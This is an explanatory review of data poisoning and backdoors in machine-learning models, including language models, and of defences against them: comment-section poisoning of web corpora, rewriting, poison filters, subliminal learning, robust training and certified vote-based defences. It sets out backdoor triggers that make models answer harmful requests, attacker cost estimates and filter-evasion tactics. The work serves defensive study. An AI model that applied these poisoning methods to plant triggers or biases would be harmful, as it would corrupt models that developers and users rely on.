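The filters evaluate the whole page, so the comment hardly affects the result. They passed 7.2% of pages with their original comments and 5.5% of poisoned pages, a difference that was not significant. The researchers also had a language model use feedback from the filters to rewrite the comments over several rounds so that more would get through, but survival did not significantly improve.

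Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. But poisoning that much would require posting a comment on every page that has a comment section. The 3.4% estimate may also be too high, because some sites have protections against automated posting that don't show up in an archived page. The filtering rates come from one set of cleaning tools, so another developer's rates could be quite different.

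Advertisers can place text on other people's pages, but this did not prove to be a workable route for attackers. The researchers found no text advertisements in over a million advertising slots in archived pages. Most slots are empty until a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl doesn't do. Even when the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a browser, none of the text they could extract from the slots came from an advertiser.

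To test the effect of comments that survive filtering, the researchers trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text praising one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. The largest model favoured the attacker's choice in 52.5% of comparisons when trained on clean text, and in 63.7% when 0.001% of its training tokens were poisoned. After clean supervised fine-tuning, the figures were 51.3% and 53.6%, so fine-tuning removed most of the bias.

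The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even 0.001% was about 520,000 poisoned tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. At a survival rate of 3.9%, an attacker would have to post on about 260,000 pages with comment sections to shift the finished model by two percentage points.

A developer could make this attack harder by removing comments during text extraction or filtering them separately from the article, but this would lose useful discussions. Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing successive snapshots of a page and treating newly added comments with more suspicion.

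### Rewriting the text

Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training, to improve quality. This also destroys any poison that depends on exact wording. Graf and colleagues tested rephrasing on poisoned documents that had passed all the filters. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite each document paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

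| What the poison teaches | What the researchers looked for afterwards | Documents in which it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repeating earlier instructions after a trigger | Repeated text | 1.0% |
| Answering harmful requests after a trigger | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Answering harmful requests after a trigger | Harmful answer | 70.0% |
| Preferring one company or product | The claim | 65.3% |

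At these rates, rewriting would reduce 250 gibberish documents to about three, so an attacker would need about 21,000 for 250 to survive. However, the triggers in this test were unusual strings, which a rewriter is likely to leave out. In the agent experiments by Hu and colleagues, the more effective trigger was a file path containing a company's name. A faithful rewrite might well keep such a name, since it looks like part of the meaning.

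Rewriting does much less against false or biased claims, because it preserves the meaning of a text, and the meaning is what makes these claims harmful. It also requires running a language model over the entire corpus, which takes far more compute than applying simple rules.

### What a 99% filter would do

Suppose a developer builds a filter specifically to find poisoned documents. It catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. The corpus has 260 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned.

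The document count is an assumption based on a model with 13 billion parameters, 20 training tokens per parameter and 1,000 tokens per document. It is plausible because *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data, reports that modern pretraining datasets contain at least hundreds of millions of documents.

The filter removes about 248 of the poisoned documents and 2.6 million clean ones. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that are poisoned, is about 0.01%, or one in 10,500. That is too low to justify accusing anyone of an attack, and there are too many flagged documents to check by hand. But a developer who only wants a safe training set can delete them all and still have 257 million documents.

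Losing 1% of the data may do very little harm if the flagged documents are a random sample, but they may have something in common. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, FineWeb's rules kept only 0.3% of genuine technical documentation. A poison filter with a similar bias could remove most of one subject or dialect while flagging only 1% of the corpus.

The share of poison that the filter catches matters much more than its precision. If that share is c, an attacker who needs 250 documents to survive has to get 250/(1 − c) into the unfiltered corpus:

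| Share caught | Poisoned documents left from 250 | Documents needed for 250 to survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 248 | About 253 |
| 90% | 25 | 2,500 |
| 99% | 2 or 3 | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | Probably none | 250,000 |

Each extra nine in a filter's catch rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, forces an attacker to plant ten times as many documents. This makes the attack more expensive and easier to notice, because 25,000 documents with a common pattern are more conspicuous than 250. A developer can therefore accept many false alarms to get a higher catch rate, provided the discarded documents are easy to replace.

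The first row shows an attack whose poisoned documents the filter can't distinguish from clean ones. It flags 1% of them, the same rate as for clean documents, and the attacker can make up for the loss by adding three more.

The main weakness of the calculation is that a 99% catch rate is always measured on a particular collection of attacks. A filter could reach it by catching every document from 99 known attacks and none from the hundredth, and a sensible attacker would choose the hundredth. Attackers can also test their documents on the filter if it is public, or on a similar one they have trained themselves, and publish only those that pass.

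The computation needed to filter a web-scale corpus is manageable, at least when the developer knows what to look for. *Deep Ignorance* describes a filter for text about biological threats that first checks each document against a list of terms. About 92% of pretraining documents contained too few of the terms to need further checking. In a corpus of 260 million documents, that would leave about 22 million for a slower, more careful classifier. Poison has no fixed vocabulary, so it is harder to design a quick first check that doesn't miss poisoned documents.

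### Detectors for fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets often have only thousands of examples, so a developer can put much more effort into each one. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested whether this helps. In their scenario, a company fine-tunes a model on conversations submitted by many users. One malicious user adds examples that make the finished model more likely to reveal questions from the other users' submissions.

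The poisoned examples look like ordinary exchanges about mathematics and contain nothing rude, dangerous or garbled. With 100 of them among 5,040 genuine examples, the attacker recovered 8.44% of the other users' questions almost word for word from one model, compared with 2.38% without poisoning.

Furukawa and Oprea tried three anomaly detectors, which learn what normal text looks like and flag whatever differs. They ran each detector on the questions alone, the answers alone and both together. They also had a language model judge whether each example was relevant, safe and respectful of privacy. Five of these ten set-ups found no poison.

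A detector called CVDD, applied to the answers, performed best. It caught 38.8% of the poisoned examples, and 36.9% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. The language-model judge caught 4.1%, and fewer than 2% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, which is no better than picking at random.

The researchers set the anomaly detectors to flag 2% of examples, roughly the true share of poison, though a real developer wouldn't know that share. Even with this advantage, the best detector would have left about 60 of the 100 poisoned examples, and in a separate test 50 were enough for the full effect. These results come from one collection of maths problems and one type of attack.

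Thota and Nilizadeh had more success with the summarisation models described earlier. Their detector takes only the top fifth of training examples in their influence ranking and checks them for toxic language, factual errors, unequal treatment of social groups and summaries whose tone contradicts the source. They report that, with 10% of the data poisoned, the detector achieved a recall (the share of poison caught) of 90.4% and a precision of 89.2%.

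They then tested an attacker who knows about the ranking and mixes examples of high, medium and low influence. Recall fell to 73.8% and precision to 84.6%. Among 1,000 poisoned examples, the number missed would rise from 96 to 262.

The true recall may be lower in both cases. Depending on the model and attack, 71% to 86% of the poisoned examples were in the top fifth, and the detector can't catch any outside it. A recall of 90% is therefore possible only if it is measured only on the poisoned examples that reached the second stage. Multiplying the recall of the two stages gives an overall recall of about 70% before the attacker adapts.

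The content checks also correspond exactly to the four kinds of poison in the tests, so poison with another purpose, such as making summaries leave out one company's failures, might pass all four checks. Like the spectral filters for images, the method needs a first training run on the suspect data.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All these filters depend on poisoned text containing some detectable sign of the poison. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, an effect in which the text may contain no such sign. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their experiment. They told one language model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those lists. The student sometimes acquired this preference and named cats as its favourite animal, although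 the lists contained no mention of them.

Inspecting such a dataset, by hand or with a program, reveals only numbers, so there is no toxic language to filter and there are no claims to fact-check.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also demonstrated it in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. But it almost disappeared when they trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o, as *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) notes. The usual explanation is that teacher and student must start from the same base model. Two copies of one network store their associations in the same weights, so a student that learns to imitate the teacher's numbers also shifts towards its other behaviours. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* suggests that the effect also depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because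 it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

An attacker who relies on this effect therefore has to know which base model the victim will fine-tune and get the victim to train on text from an altered copy of it. Reading the data can't help a developer detect this attack, but they can reduce the risk by recording which model generated each synthetic example and refusing data from unknown variants of their own base model.

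Draganov and colleagues also report that their own attack on fine-tuning data survived every data-level defence they tested. They advise developers to supplement filtering with audits of the trained model and with methods that examine its internal workings. In their audits, asking one poisoned model direct questions about its preferences raised suspicion in every evaluation, compared with 30% of evaluations for an unpoisoned model. The same questions worked much less well when the planted preference appeared only after a trigger.

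## Can the training method limit what bad examples do?

Filters and audits work only if they detect some sign of the poison. Robust training uses a learning rule designed to limit how much a limited number of bad examples can affect the model, even if nobody finds them. The developer chooses the rule before the run, and it acts while the model learns. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) likewise sorts defences by whether they act before, during or after training.

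Ordinary tuning leaves the training objective as an average over every example, so an example that the model fits badly can influence training as much as its loss allows. Robust training methods either drop some examples during training or cap the influence of each one.

### Medians and trimmed means

In the one-number example, five planted 23s among 95 genuine 3s moved the mean to 4 but left the median at 3. A trimmed mean that drops the most extreme tenth of the values (here, the five 23s and five of the 3s) also gives 3, however extreme the planted values are.

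Training produces the median if the loss is the distance |w − z| between the model's number w and each value z, instead of the squared distance. With squared error, each value pulls on w with strength 2|w − z|, so distant values pull hardest. With plain distance, every value pulls equally hard, so the 95 genuine values outweigh the five planted ones. This works if fewer than half the values are planted. The trimmed mean tolerates fewer planted values, because with 11 of them one survives the trimming and moves the answer to 3.2.

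The median and the trimmed mean both treat a small, distant group of values as a mistake, but the group might be genuine. If the values are blood measurements and the five 23s come from patients with a rare disease, the true average is 4, and both rules ignore those patients. As with the newsletters in the spam-filter example, the data alone can't show whether the group is genuine or a mistake.

### Discarding the examples that the model fits worst

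Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, apply the idea of trimming to any model that has a loss for each example:

1. Train a model on all the data.
2. Compute its loss on every example.
3. Keep a fixed share of the examples, those with the lowest losses.
4. Train a new model on the examples kept.
5. Return to step 2 with the full dataset, and repeat for several rounds.

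An example left out in one round can come back in the next if the new model fits it well. The developer needs an upper estimate of the contamination rate, α, to decide what share of the examples to keep. For linear models with correct inputs but some wrong outputs, Shen and Sanghavi prove that each round at least halves the distance to the true weights, apart from an error caused by ordinary noise in the clean data. The proof requires a large enough share of the data to be clean and the developer to keep less than that share.

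They also tested the method on CIFAR-10 with deliberately wrong labels. Every mislabelled image in a class had the same wrong label, which misleads a classifier more than random errors do. In these tests, the developer kept a share of the data five percentage points smaller than the share that was clean.

| Correct labels in the data | Accuracy when training on everything | Accuracy with trimming | Accuracy when training only on correct labels |
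|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86.6% | 90.0% | 91.7% |
| 80% | 80.2% | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| 70% | 73.5% | 87.1% | 90.7% |
| 60% | 62.0% | 81.0% | 90.1% |

Trimming also worked against a simple backdoor. Shen and Sanghavi added 250 mislabelled images with a small mark, about 0.5% of the data, and discarded 2% of the data in each round. In four tests, the attack success rate fell from 96–98% to at most 1.3%, and accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

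This result depended on stopping the first four rounds of training early. The two-number model, in which b is what the trigger adds to the prediction, shows why. After 6 steps the loss is about 354 on each planted value and below 0.01 on each clean one, so the planted values are easy to discard. By the end of training, w = 3 and b = 20 fit every example exactly, so all the losses are zero and ranking examples by loss no longer separates the planted values from the clean ones.

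Trimming can also discard valid examples that belong to a minority group. Shen and Sanghavi analyse data that mix several groups, each following its own rule, and show that the method can learn one group's rule and ignore the others. In one experiment, they trained an image generator on 80% handwritten digits and 20% pictures of clothing. After five rounds it produced only digits. The experiment was meant to exclude the clothing, but the method would have done the same if the clothing had belonged in the data.

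### Gradients that point the same way

An attacker can defeat trimming with poison that has a low loss. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) notes that the model often fits coordinated poison better than it fits the clean data. The paper demonstrates this on artificial data with a linear classifier whose test error was 5.8% without poison. When the attacker added 1.5% poison, discarding the examples with the highest loss left an error of more than 30%.

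Their own method, Sever, uses gradients to look for planted examples. When training stops, the gradients of all the examples add up to roughly zero. In the one-number example, at w = 4, the 95 genuine values have a gradient of 2 each and the 5 planted values have a gradient of −38 each, so the totals of 190 and −190 cancel. A few planted examples can balance many clean ones only if their gradients are large and point in similar directions. To find this pattern, Sever applies the same calculation as spectral signatures, the filter described earlier, to gradients instead of a network's internal features. It trains a model, finds the direction in which the examples' gradients vary most, removes the examples furthest out along it, and repeats the process with the rest.

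Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on the Enron spam data, using the attack that Koh and colleagues designed to get past filters. With 1% poison, the error was 7.3% under the worst of 96 versions of the attack, compared with 3% on clean data. The simpler methods they tested had worst-case errors between 13.4% and 20.5%.

With 3% poison, Sever's worst error rose to 13.5%. In the first round, the classifier classified some of the poisoned emails correctly, so their gradients were zero and Sever couldn't detect them. After Sever removed other poisoned emails, the classifier began to get these wrong and their scores rose sharply, but the developers had allowed only two rounds of removal. A third round kept the error at or below 7.4% in all six attacks that had caused this problem.

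Sever's guarantee requires the gradients of clean examples to have limited variance in every direction. If that variance is at most σ², Sever usually ends at a point where the gradient of the true loss is no larger than a constant times σ√α, plus an allowance for imperfect training. This bound doesn't grow with the number of features, while simpler ways of removing outliers tolerate less poison as features are added.

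The guarantee also covers neural networks, but it concerns the loss on clean data, so it doesn't rule out a backdoor. In the two-number model, at w = 3 and b = 20, the gradient of the clean loss is zero, which satisfies the guarantee, but the trigger still adds 20 to the prediction. The planted values also have zero gradients there, so Sever has nothing to remove. Sever might find them earlier in training, but the guarantee doesn't cover this, and Diakonikolas and colleagues tested only linear models.

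### Examples that the model learns too quickly

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and found that the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. A trigger always comes with the same label, so it is easier to learn than the difference between a cat and a dog. The paper's method is based on this difference in speed, which is the opposite of what Shen and Sanghavi observed.

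Using the same dataset and a similar network, Shen and Sanghavi had found that poisoned images were harder to fit early in training. The amount of poison probably explains the disagreement. Shen and Sanghavi planted 250 images, whereas Li and colleagues planted 5,000 and found that the loss on poisoned images falls faster at higher contamination rates. A developer who doesn't know α therefore can't be sure which end of the ranking contains the poison.

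Anti-backdoor learning uses the fast-learned examples in two stages. During the first 20 of 100 epochs, whenever the loss on an example falls below 0.5, the training code reverses the update to raise it again. This keeps the loss on most clean images near 0.5, but the loss on many poisoned images still falls well below that. At the end of this stage, the developer isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.

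In the second stage, training lowers the loss on the remaining 99% and raises it on the isolated 1%:

L(θ) = (average loss on the 99%) − (average loss on the isolated 1%)

If the isolated images are poisoned, this teaches the model not to give the attacker's label to images with the trigger. Most of the poison is still in the other 99% of the data and teaches the model to give that label, but in most tests the isolated images had the stronger effect. Just leaving out the isolated images was not enough to remove the backdoor. In a test that isolated 20% of the data, the researchers dropped those images and continued training all the layers, and the backdoor still worked 99% of the time.

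The method cut the average success rate of ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.7% to 7.7%. On data with no poison, it lowered accuracy only from 89.1% to 88.4%. Part of the improvement may come from random cropping and other changes to the training images. The researchers used these changes with the defence but left them out of the undefended runs because they weaken backdoors.

The developer doesn't need to know α exactly, and the method coped with far more poison than the 1% it isolated. The table gives the attack success rate after the defence for four attacks:

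| Attack | 10% poison | 50% poison | 70% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Trojan | 3.8% | 16.1% | 29.3% |
| Blend, which mixes another picture into the image | 16.2% | 27.3% | 62.3% |
| Dynamic, whose trigger differs between images | 18.5% | 25.7% | 69.4% |

Very small amounts of poison are a more serious problem for language models. The method assumes that the isolated share is much smaller than the poisoned share, α. In a corpus of 260 million documents, 1% is 2.6 million, so even if all 250 poisoned documents were isolated, they would make up fewer than one in 10,000 of the isolated documents. The second stage would then mostly train the model to get ordinary text wrong. To avoid this, a developer would have to isolate only a few hundred documents and hope that no ordinary boilerplate was easier to learn than the poison.

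An attacker who knows about such a defence can try to make the poison slower to learn. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), whose defence also relies on poison being learned faster, describes an attacker who optimises the examples to do this.

*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) describes a defence that separates examples by how much their loss falls. The researchers tested it against a trigger designed to make the fall similar for clean and poisoned images. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time without the defence and 1.4% with it. The result is encouraging, but the same researchers built both the attack and the defence. Li and colleagues argue that a trigger must be easy to learn to be effective, so an attacker who slows the learning down would need more poisoned examples.

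### Capping the pull of each example

Trimming, Sever and anti-backdoor learning all have to work out which examples are suspicious. Gradient clipping applies the same limit to every example and so avoids this step. Before each update, the training code computes a separate gradient g for every example in the batch. If its length ‖g‖ exceeds a bound C, the code scales it down to C:

g ← g / max(1, ‖g‖ / C)

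The code then averages the clipped gradients and takes a step as usual. Clipping has to come before averaging, because clipping only the average would make the step smaller but could still leave one example accounting for most of it.

In the one-number example, clipping moves the point where the pulls cancel. Near w = 3 each genuine value pulls with a strength of 2(w − 3), while each planted value pulls with strength C. The pulls cancel when

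0.95 · 2(w − 3) = 0.05 · C, so w = 3 + C/38

With C = 2 the answer is 3.05, and it is still 3.05 if the attacker plants values of 2,003. With C = 38 the bound is too high to affect the planted values, and the answer is 4, the ordinary mean. As C approaches zero, the answer approaches the median.

Clipping limits the influence of each example but not their combined influence. With 10 planted values instead of five, the error at C = 2 rises from 0.05 to 0.11.

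Clipping does even less against a backdoor. In the two-number model, with a clipping bound of 2 and a step size of 0.1, b takes about 2,700 steps to reach 19.3 instead of 350. But w = 3 and b = 20 still fit every value perfectly, so all the gradients are zero there and clipping doesn't change the final answer.

### Adding noise to the clipped gradients

Differentially private training adds random noise to the clipped gradients. Researchers developed it to stop a model from revealing any one person's data, but it also applies to an attacker's example, which is one entry in the data like any other. *R+R* (Morsbach, Reubold and Strufe) describes the standard algorithm, DP-SGD. It clips each example's gradient to a maximum length C, adds up the gradients in the batch, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of C times a chosen noise multiplier, and divides by the batch size.

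Let M be the whole training process, including its random choices. It satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible trained models,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

Here ε is the privacy budget, not the error rates it stood for in earlier sections, and δ is a very small allowance. S can be any outcome the developer cares about, such as all the models that classify a certain photograph of a dog as a cat. If δ is zero, changing one training example can multiply the probability of that outcome by at most e^ε.

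For k changed examples, consider a chain of datasets that starts with the clean one, d₀, and changes one example at a time until it reaches the poisoned one, dₖ. Applying the definition to each step gives

Pr[M(dₖ) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(dₖ₋₁) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(d₀) ∈ S]

With ε = 1 and three changed examples, the factor is e³, or about 20. If a model trained on clean data has a 0.1% chance of making the mistake the attacker wants, the poison can raise that chance to at most about 2%. With seven examples, the factor is about 1,100, which puts the limit above 100%, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out. With 250 examples, the factor has 109 digits. A positive δ weakens the guarantee further by adding a little to the limit for each changed example.

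A smaller ε would give a stronger guarantee, but to keep the factor for 250 examples at about 20, ε would have to be 0.012. Morsbach and colleagues trained models with ε between 3 and 7.5, which they describe as commonly used values. Even these models perform worse than ones trained without differential privacy. At ε = 7.5, the factor for a single changed example is about 1,800.

These are worst-case limits, and an attacker may achieve much less in practice. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) tested clipping and noise against actual attacks, including with settings that provide no meaningful privacy. They found that the gradients of poisoned examples tend to be larger than those of clean examples and to point in different directions.

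In the tests below, a developer retrained an existing model on data containing correctly labelled poisoned examples aimed at one input. The last column gives the share of its original accuracy that the model lost.

| Task and amount of poison | Defence | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers' purchase records, one example | Clipping | 46.6% | 9.3% | Under 10% |
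| CIFAR-10, one example | Clipping and noise | 50.0% | 21.2% | 15% |
| Purchase records, several examples | Clipping | 100% | Over 94% | About 1% |
| Purchase records, several examples | Clipping and noise | 100% | 7.1% | 75% |

Clipping worked well against a single poisoned example. When the attacker could use several, tightening the clipping bound from 8 to 0.1 raised the average number of poisoned examples needed from about one to more than five, but the attack still nearly always succeeded. Noise stopped most of these attacks by making it harder for many small pulls to add up in the same direction, but the resulting model was almost useless.

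Hong and colleagues also tested attacks on overall accuracy, using a classifier that told dresses from coats. The attacker added poison equal to 40% of the clean data. When the poison was images with randomly flipped labels, clipping reduced the accuracy drop from 2.8% to 1.1%. Clipping didn't help against a stronger attack, and one clipping setting increased the accuracy drop from 17.8% to 21.7%. In that attack, 3,970 of the 4,320 planted examples were the same coat, so their clipped gradients all pointed in the same direction.

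These experiments used small models with at most a few layers, so their figures can't be carried over to language models. Clipping limits each example's contribution in any model, but an attacker with 250 documents can still make 250 contributions.

### Blending and cutting up images

Data augmentation randomly changes training images so that the model sees more variety. Mixup blends two images and their labels, while CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion.

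Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) found in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* that strong data augmentation significantly weakens targeted poisoning and backdoors, even when the attacker adapts to it. In their backdoor tests, CutMix greatly reduced the effect of the attack and raised validation accuracy by 9%, whereas the noise in private training usually lowers accuracy.

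A likely reason is that blending and pasting break the fixed link between trigger and label. A pasted rectangle may cover a sticker, or carry it into an image labelled mostly as something else. A trigger spread over the whole image would be harder to cover, and these techniques don't apply directly to text. Augmentation also doesn't guarantee protection, since an attacker can look for a trigger that survives it.

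### Is the clipping bound just another hyperparameter?

The developer sets the clipping bound C before training and can tune it, so C is a hyperparameter. If the choice of C reduces the effect of poison, tuning may seem able to undo poisoning.

Clipping works because it changes the learning rule. A learning rate scales every gradient equally, so it doesn't change the relative influence of clean and poisoned examples. A clipping bound of 2, however, shrinks the gradient of each planted value from about 40 to 2 and leaves the small gradients of the genuine values unchanged. The share of examples that trimming keeps is the same kind of hyperparameter as C.

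In DP-SGD, the privacy guarantee doesn't depend on the clipping bound C. The noise grows in proportion to C, so ε depends only on the noise multiplier, the batch size, the number of epochs, the number of examples and δ. But C strongly affects accuracy. Morsbach and colleagues tested 3,822 combinations of settings and found that C and the learning rate together explained about 60% of the variation in accuracy. In image classification, a large value of one usually worked best with a small value of the other.

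Tuning C for accuracy on poisoned validation data can switch the defence off, just as tuning set λ to zero earlier. In the one-number example, it would set the bound at 38 or more, which is too high to clip the planted values. Shen and Sanghavi suggest using cross-validation to choose how much data to keep, but on these values that would result in keeping everything.

The developer therefore has to choose the bound in some other way. If a few trusted values are available, the search would select the smallest bound on offer, because w gets closer to 3 as C shrinks. Without trusted values, the developer has to decide how much influence any one example should have, and accept that genuine but unusual examples will also have less influence.

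## Can a model be guaranteed against a given number of poisoned examples?

A certificate is a proof that a given prediction stays the same with up to a stated number of poisoned examples, whatever they contain. The privacy-based guarantee is similar, but with ordinary settings it covered only a handful of examples. Other methods cover tens or hundreds, mostly by training many models instead of one.

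### What a certificate promises

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "cat" with a certificate of 20. This means the same training procedure would have produced "cat" even if someone had added or removed up to 20 training examples. So if the developer's dataset already contains up to 20 planted examples, a classifier trained without them would have given the same answer. The developer can therefore compute the certificate without clean data, but has to judge how many planted examples are plausible.

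An unchanged prediction can still be wrong. If the classifier would label a photograph of a dog as a cat even without poisoning, the certificate guarantees that it will keep that wrong label for any amount of poisoning up to the certified size. A program that answered "cat" to everything, whatever its training data, would have an unlimited certificate on every input. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and with a certificate of at least a given size.

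Certificates of this kind apply to one input at a time. The worst-case error limits for learning from poisoned data apply instead to the average error over genuine inputs, which can be low even when the model misclassifies the one photograph the attacker targeted.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, certify predictions with a vote:

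1. Choose a number of parts, k.
2. Compute a hash of each training example, a number that depends only on that example, and use it to assign the example to one of the k parts.
3. Train a separate model on each part.
4. Show a new input to all k models and return the class with the most votes. If two classes tie, return the one that comes first in a fixed list.

For images, the hash was the sum of the pixel values. If the examples were instead assigned to parts in order, inserting one at the start would push all the later ones into different parts and could change every model. Training also has to be exactly repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sorted the examples in each part and fixed the random seed.

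An inserted example lands in one part and so affects one model. The proof assumes the worst case, in which a single example lets the attacker choose that model's vote. Switching the vote from the leading class to the runner-up does the most damage, because the leader loses a vote and the runner-up gains one, which shrinks the gap between them by 2. Removing an example also shrinks the gap by at most 2, so r insertions or removals shrink it by at most 2r.

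Take 250 models, of which 150 vote "cat", 60 vote "dog" and the rest are scattered over other classes. The gap is 90. After 44 changes "cat" still leads by 106 to 104, and after 45 the score is 105 each. If "cat" comes first in the list, it wins the tie and the certificate is 45. If "dog" comes first, the certificate is only 44. In general,

r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the leader and a rival, t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 if not, and the brackets mean rounding down. The certificate is the smallest r over all the rivals.

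Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the altered version may belong in a different part. A certificate of 45 therefore covers 45 planted examples but only 22 altered ones. No certificate can exceed k/2, which is 125 here, and reaching that limit requires all the models to agree. An attacker who puts a hundred poisoned examples into one part still controls only one vote, so an efficient attack spreads them across many parts.

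*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the proof also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't fool a model trained on clean data. But every input has its own certificate. A classifier could have large certificates on ordinary stop signs and a tiny one on a stop sign with the attacker's sticker, so test results on images without the trigger don't show how well the vote resists a backdoor.

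### The cost in accuracy

Each model in the vote learns from only a small part of the data. The table shows how much this reduced accuracy in the original experiments on handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The median certificate is the number of insertions or removals at which certified accuracy is 50%.

| Dataset | Parts | Images per part (about) | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
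|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| GTSRB | 50 | 780 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 390 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

These figures are six years old and mainly of historical interest, but the trade-off remains. Digits are easy enough that models that are each wrong half the time still reach 93% accuracy when they vote, presumably because their mistakes are spread over nine other digits. On CIFAR-10, which is harder, the vote with 50 parts was right 70% of the time, whereas the single network that Dey and Islam trained on all the clean images reached 92.6%, though with a different design. In return, the median certificate was 9 images out of 50,000. Splitting the data into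 more parts raised the highest possible certificate but weakened the models so much that the actual certificates shrank.

The number of parts is a hyperparameter, and a search that scores only clean accuracy would tend to choose a single part, which gives no guarantee. The clipping bound had the same problem.

Splitting the data reduces accuracy much less if the attacker can change labels but not images. Each model can then learn visual features from all the images and use only the labels from its own part. With 1,000 parts of 50 labels each, Levine and Feizi got 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a median certificate of 392 changed labels.

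Even this simple count understates the protection, since one wrong label is rarely enough to change a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many labels an attacker must change to switch each model's vote. Suppose that ten models split 8 to 2 and the leader wins ties. The simple count gives a certificate of 3. But if each model needs at least 60 changed labels to switch, the attacker must change at least 240 labels to switch the four models needed, so the certificate is 239.

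With CIFAR-10 split into ten parts, the median number of changed labels this method certified against was up to 26.5% higher than with the simple count and 1,000 parts. The exact calculation applies only to changed labels, and only to networks wide enough to be approximated by a simpler mathematical model. Mohgaonkar and colleagues still describe partition voting as the state of the art among certified defences against poisoning in general. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends partition voting by using each example to train several models, in a fixed pattern that allows larger certificates.

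### Limiting the damage after a fixed filter

A guarantee can also cover a model's overall loss. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) consider a developer who removes outliers and trains a simple classifier on the remaining data. If the outlier filter is fixed in advance, the attacker can only use examples that it accepts.

Let there be n clean examples and m planted ones, and let F be the set of all examples that the filter accepts. Losses are never negative, so the total loss on the clean examples can't exceed the total on clean and planted ones together. Training makes that combined total as small as possible, so the trained model does at least as well on it as any other weights θ. Assuming the filter keeps the clean data, this gives, for every θ,

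clean loss of the trained model ≤ clean loss of θ + (m/n) · (largest loss of θ on anything in F)

where "clean loss" is the average over the clean examples. The right-hand side doesn't depend on which examples the attacker plants. The developer looks for the θ that makes it smallest, and no attack with m examples can do more damage than that.

In the one-number example, with 95 genuine 3s and five planted values, suppose the filter accepts anything from 0 to 6. Choosing w = 3 gives a clean loss of zero and a largest possible loss of 9, so the limit is (5/95) · 9, or about 0.47. Without the filter there would be no limit. The worst the attacker can do is plant five 6s, which moves w to 3.15 and the clean loss to 0.02. The limit is loose because the model can't fit the planted values, and it gets tighter when the model can.

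Steinhardt and colleagues applied this to two image tasks, telling 1s from 7s and dogs from fish, with a filter that removed images far from the true centre of their class. Even when the attacker added poison equal to 30% of the clean data, the certified error was at most 7% for the digits and 10% for the animals. The strongest attacks they found reached only 4% error. Film reviews were much easier to attack, and 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% despite the filter. The attacker could exploit the reviews' 89,527 different words, most of which were irrelevant to whether a review was favourable.

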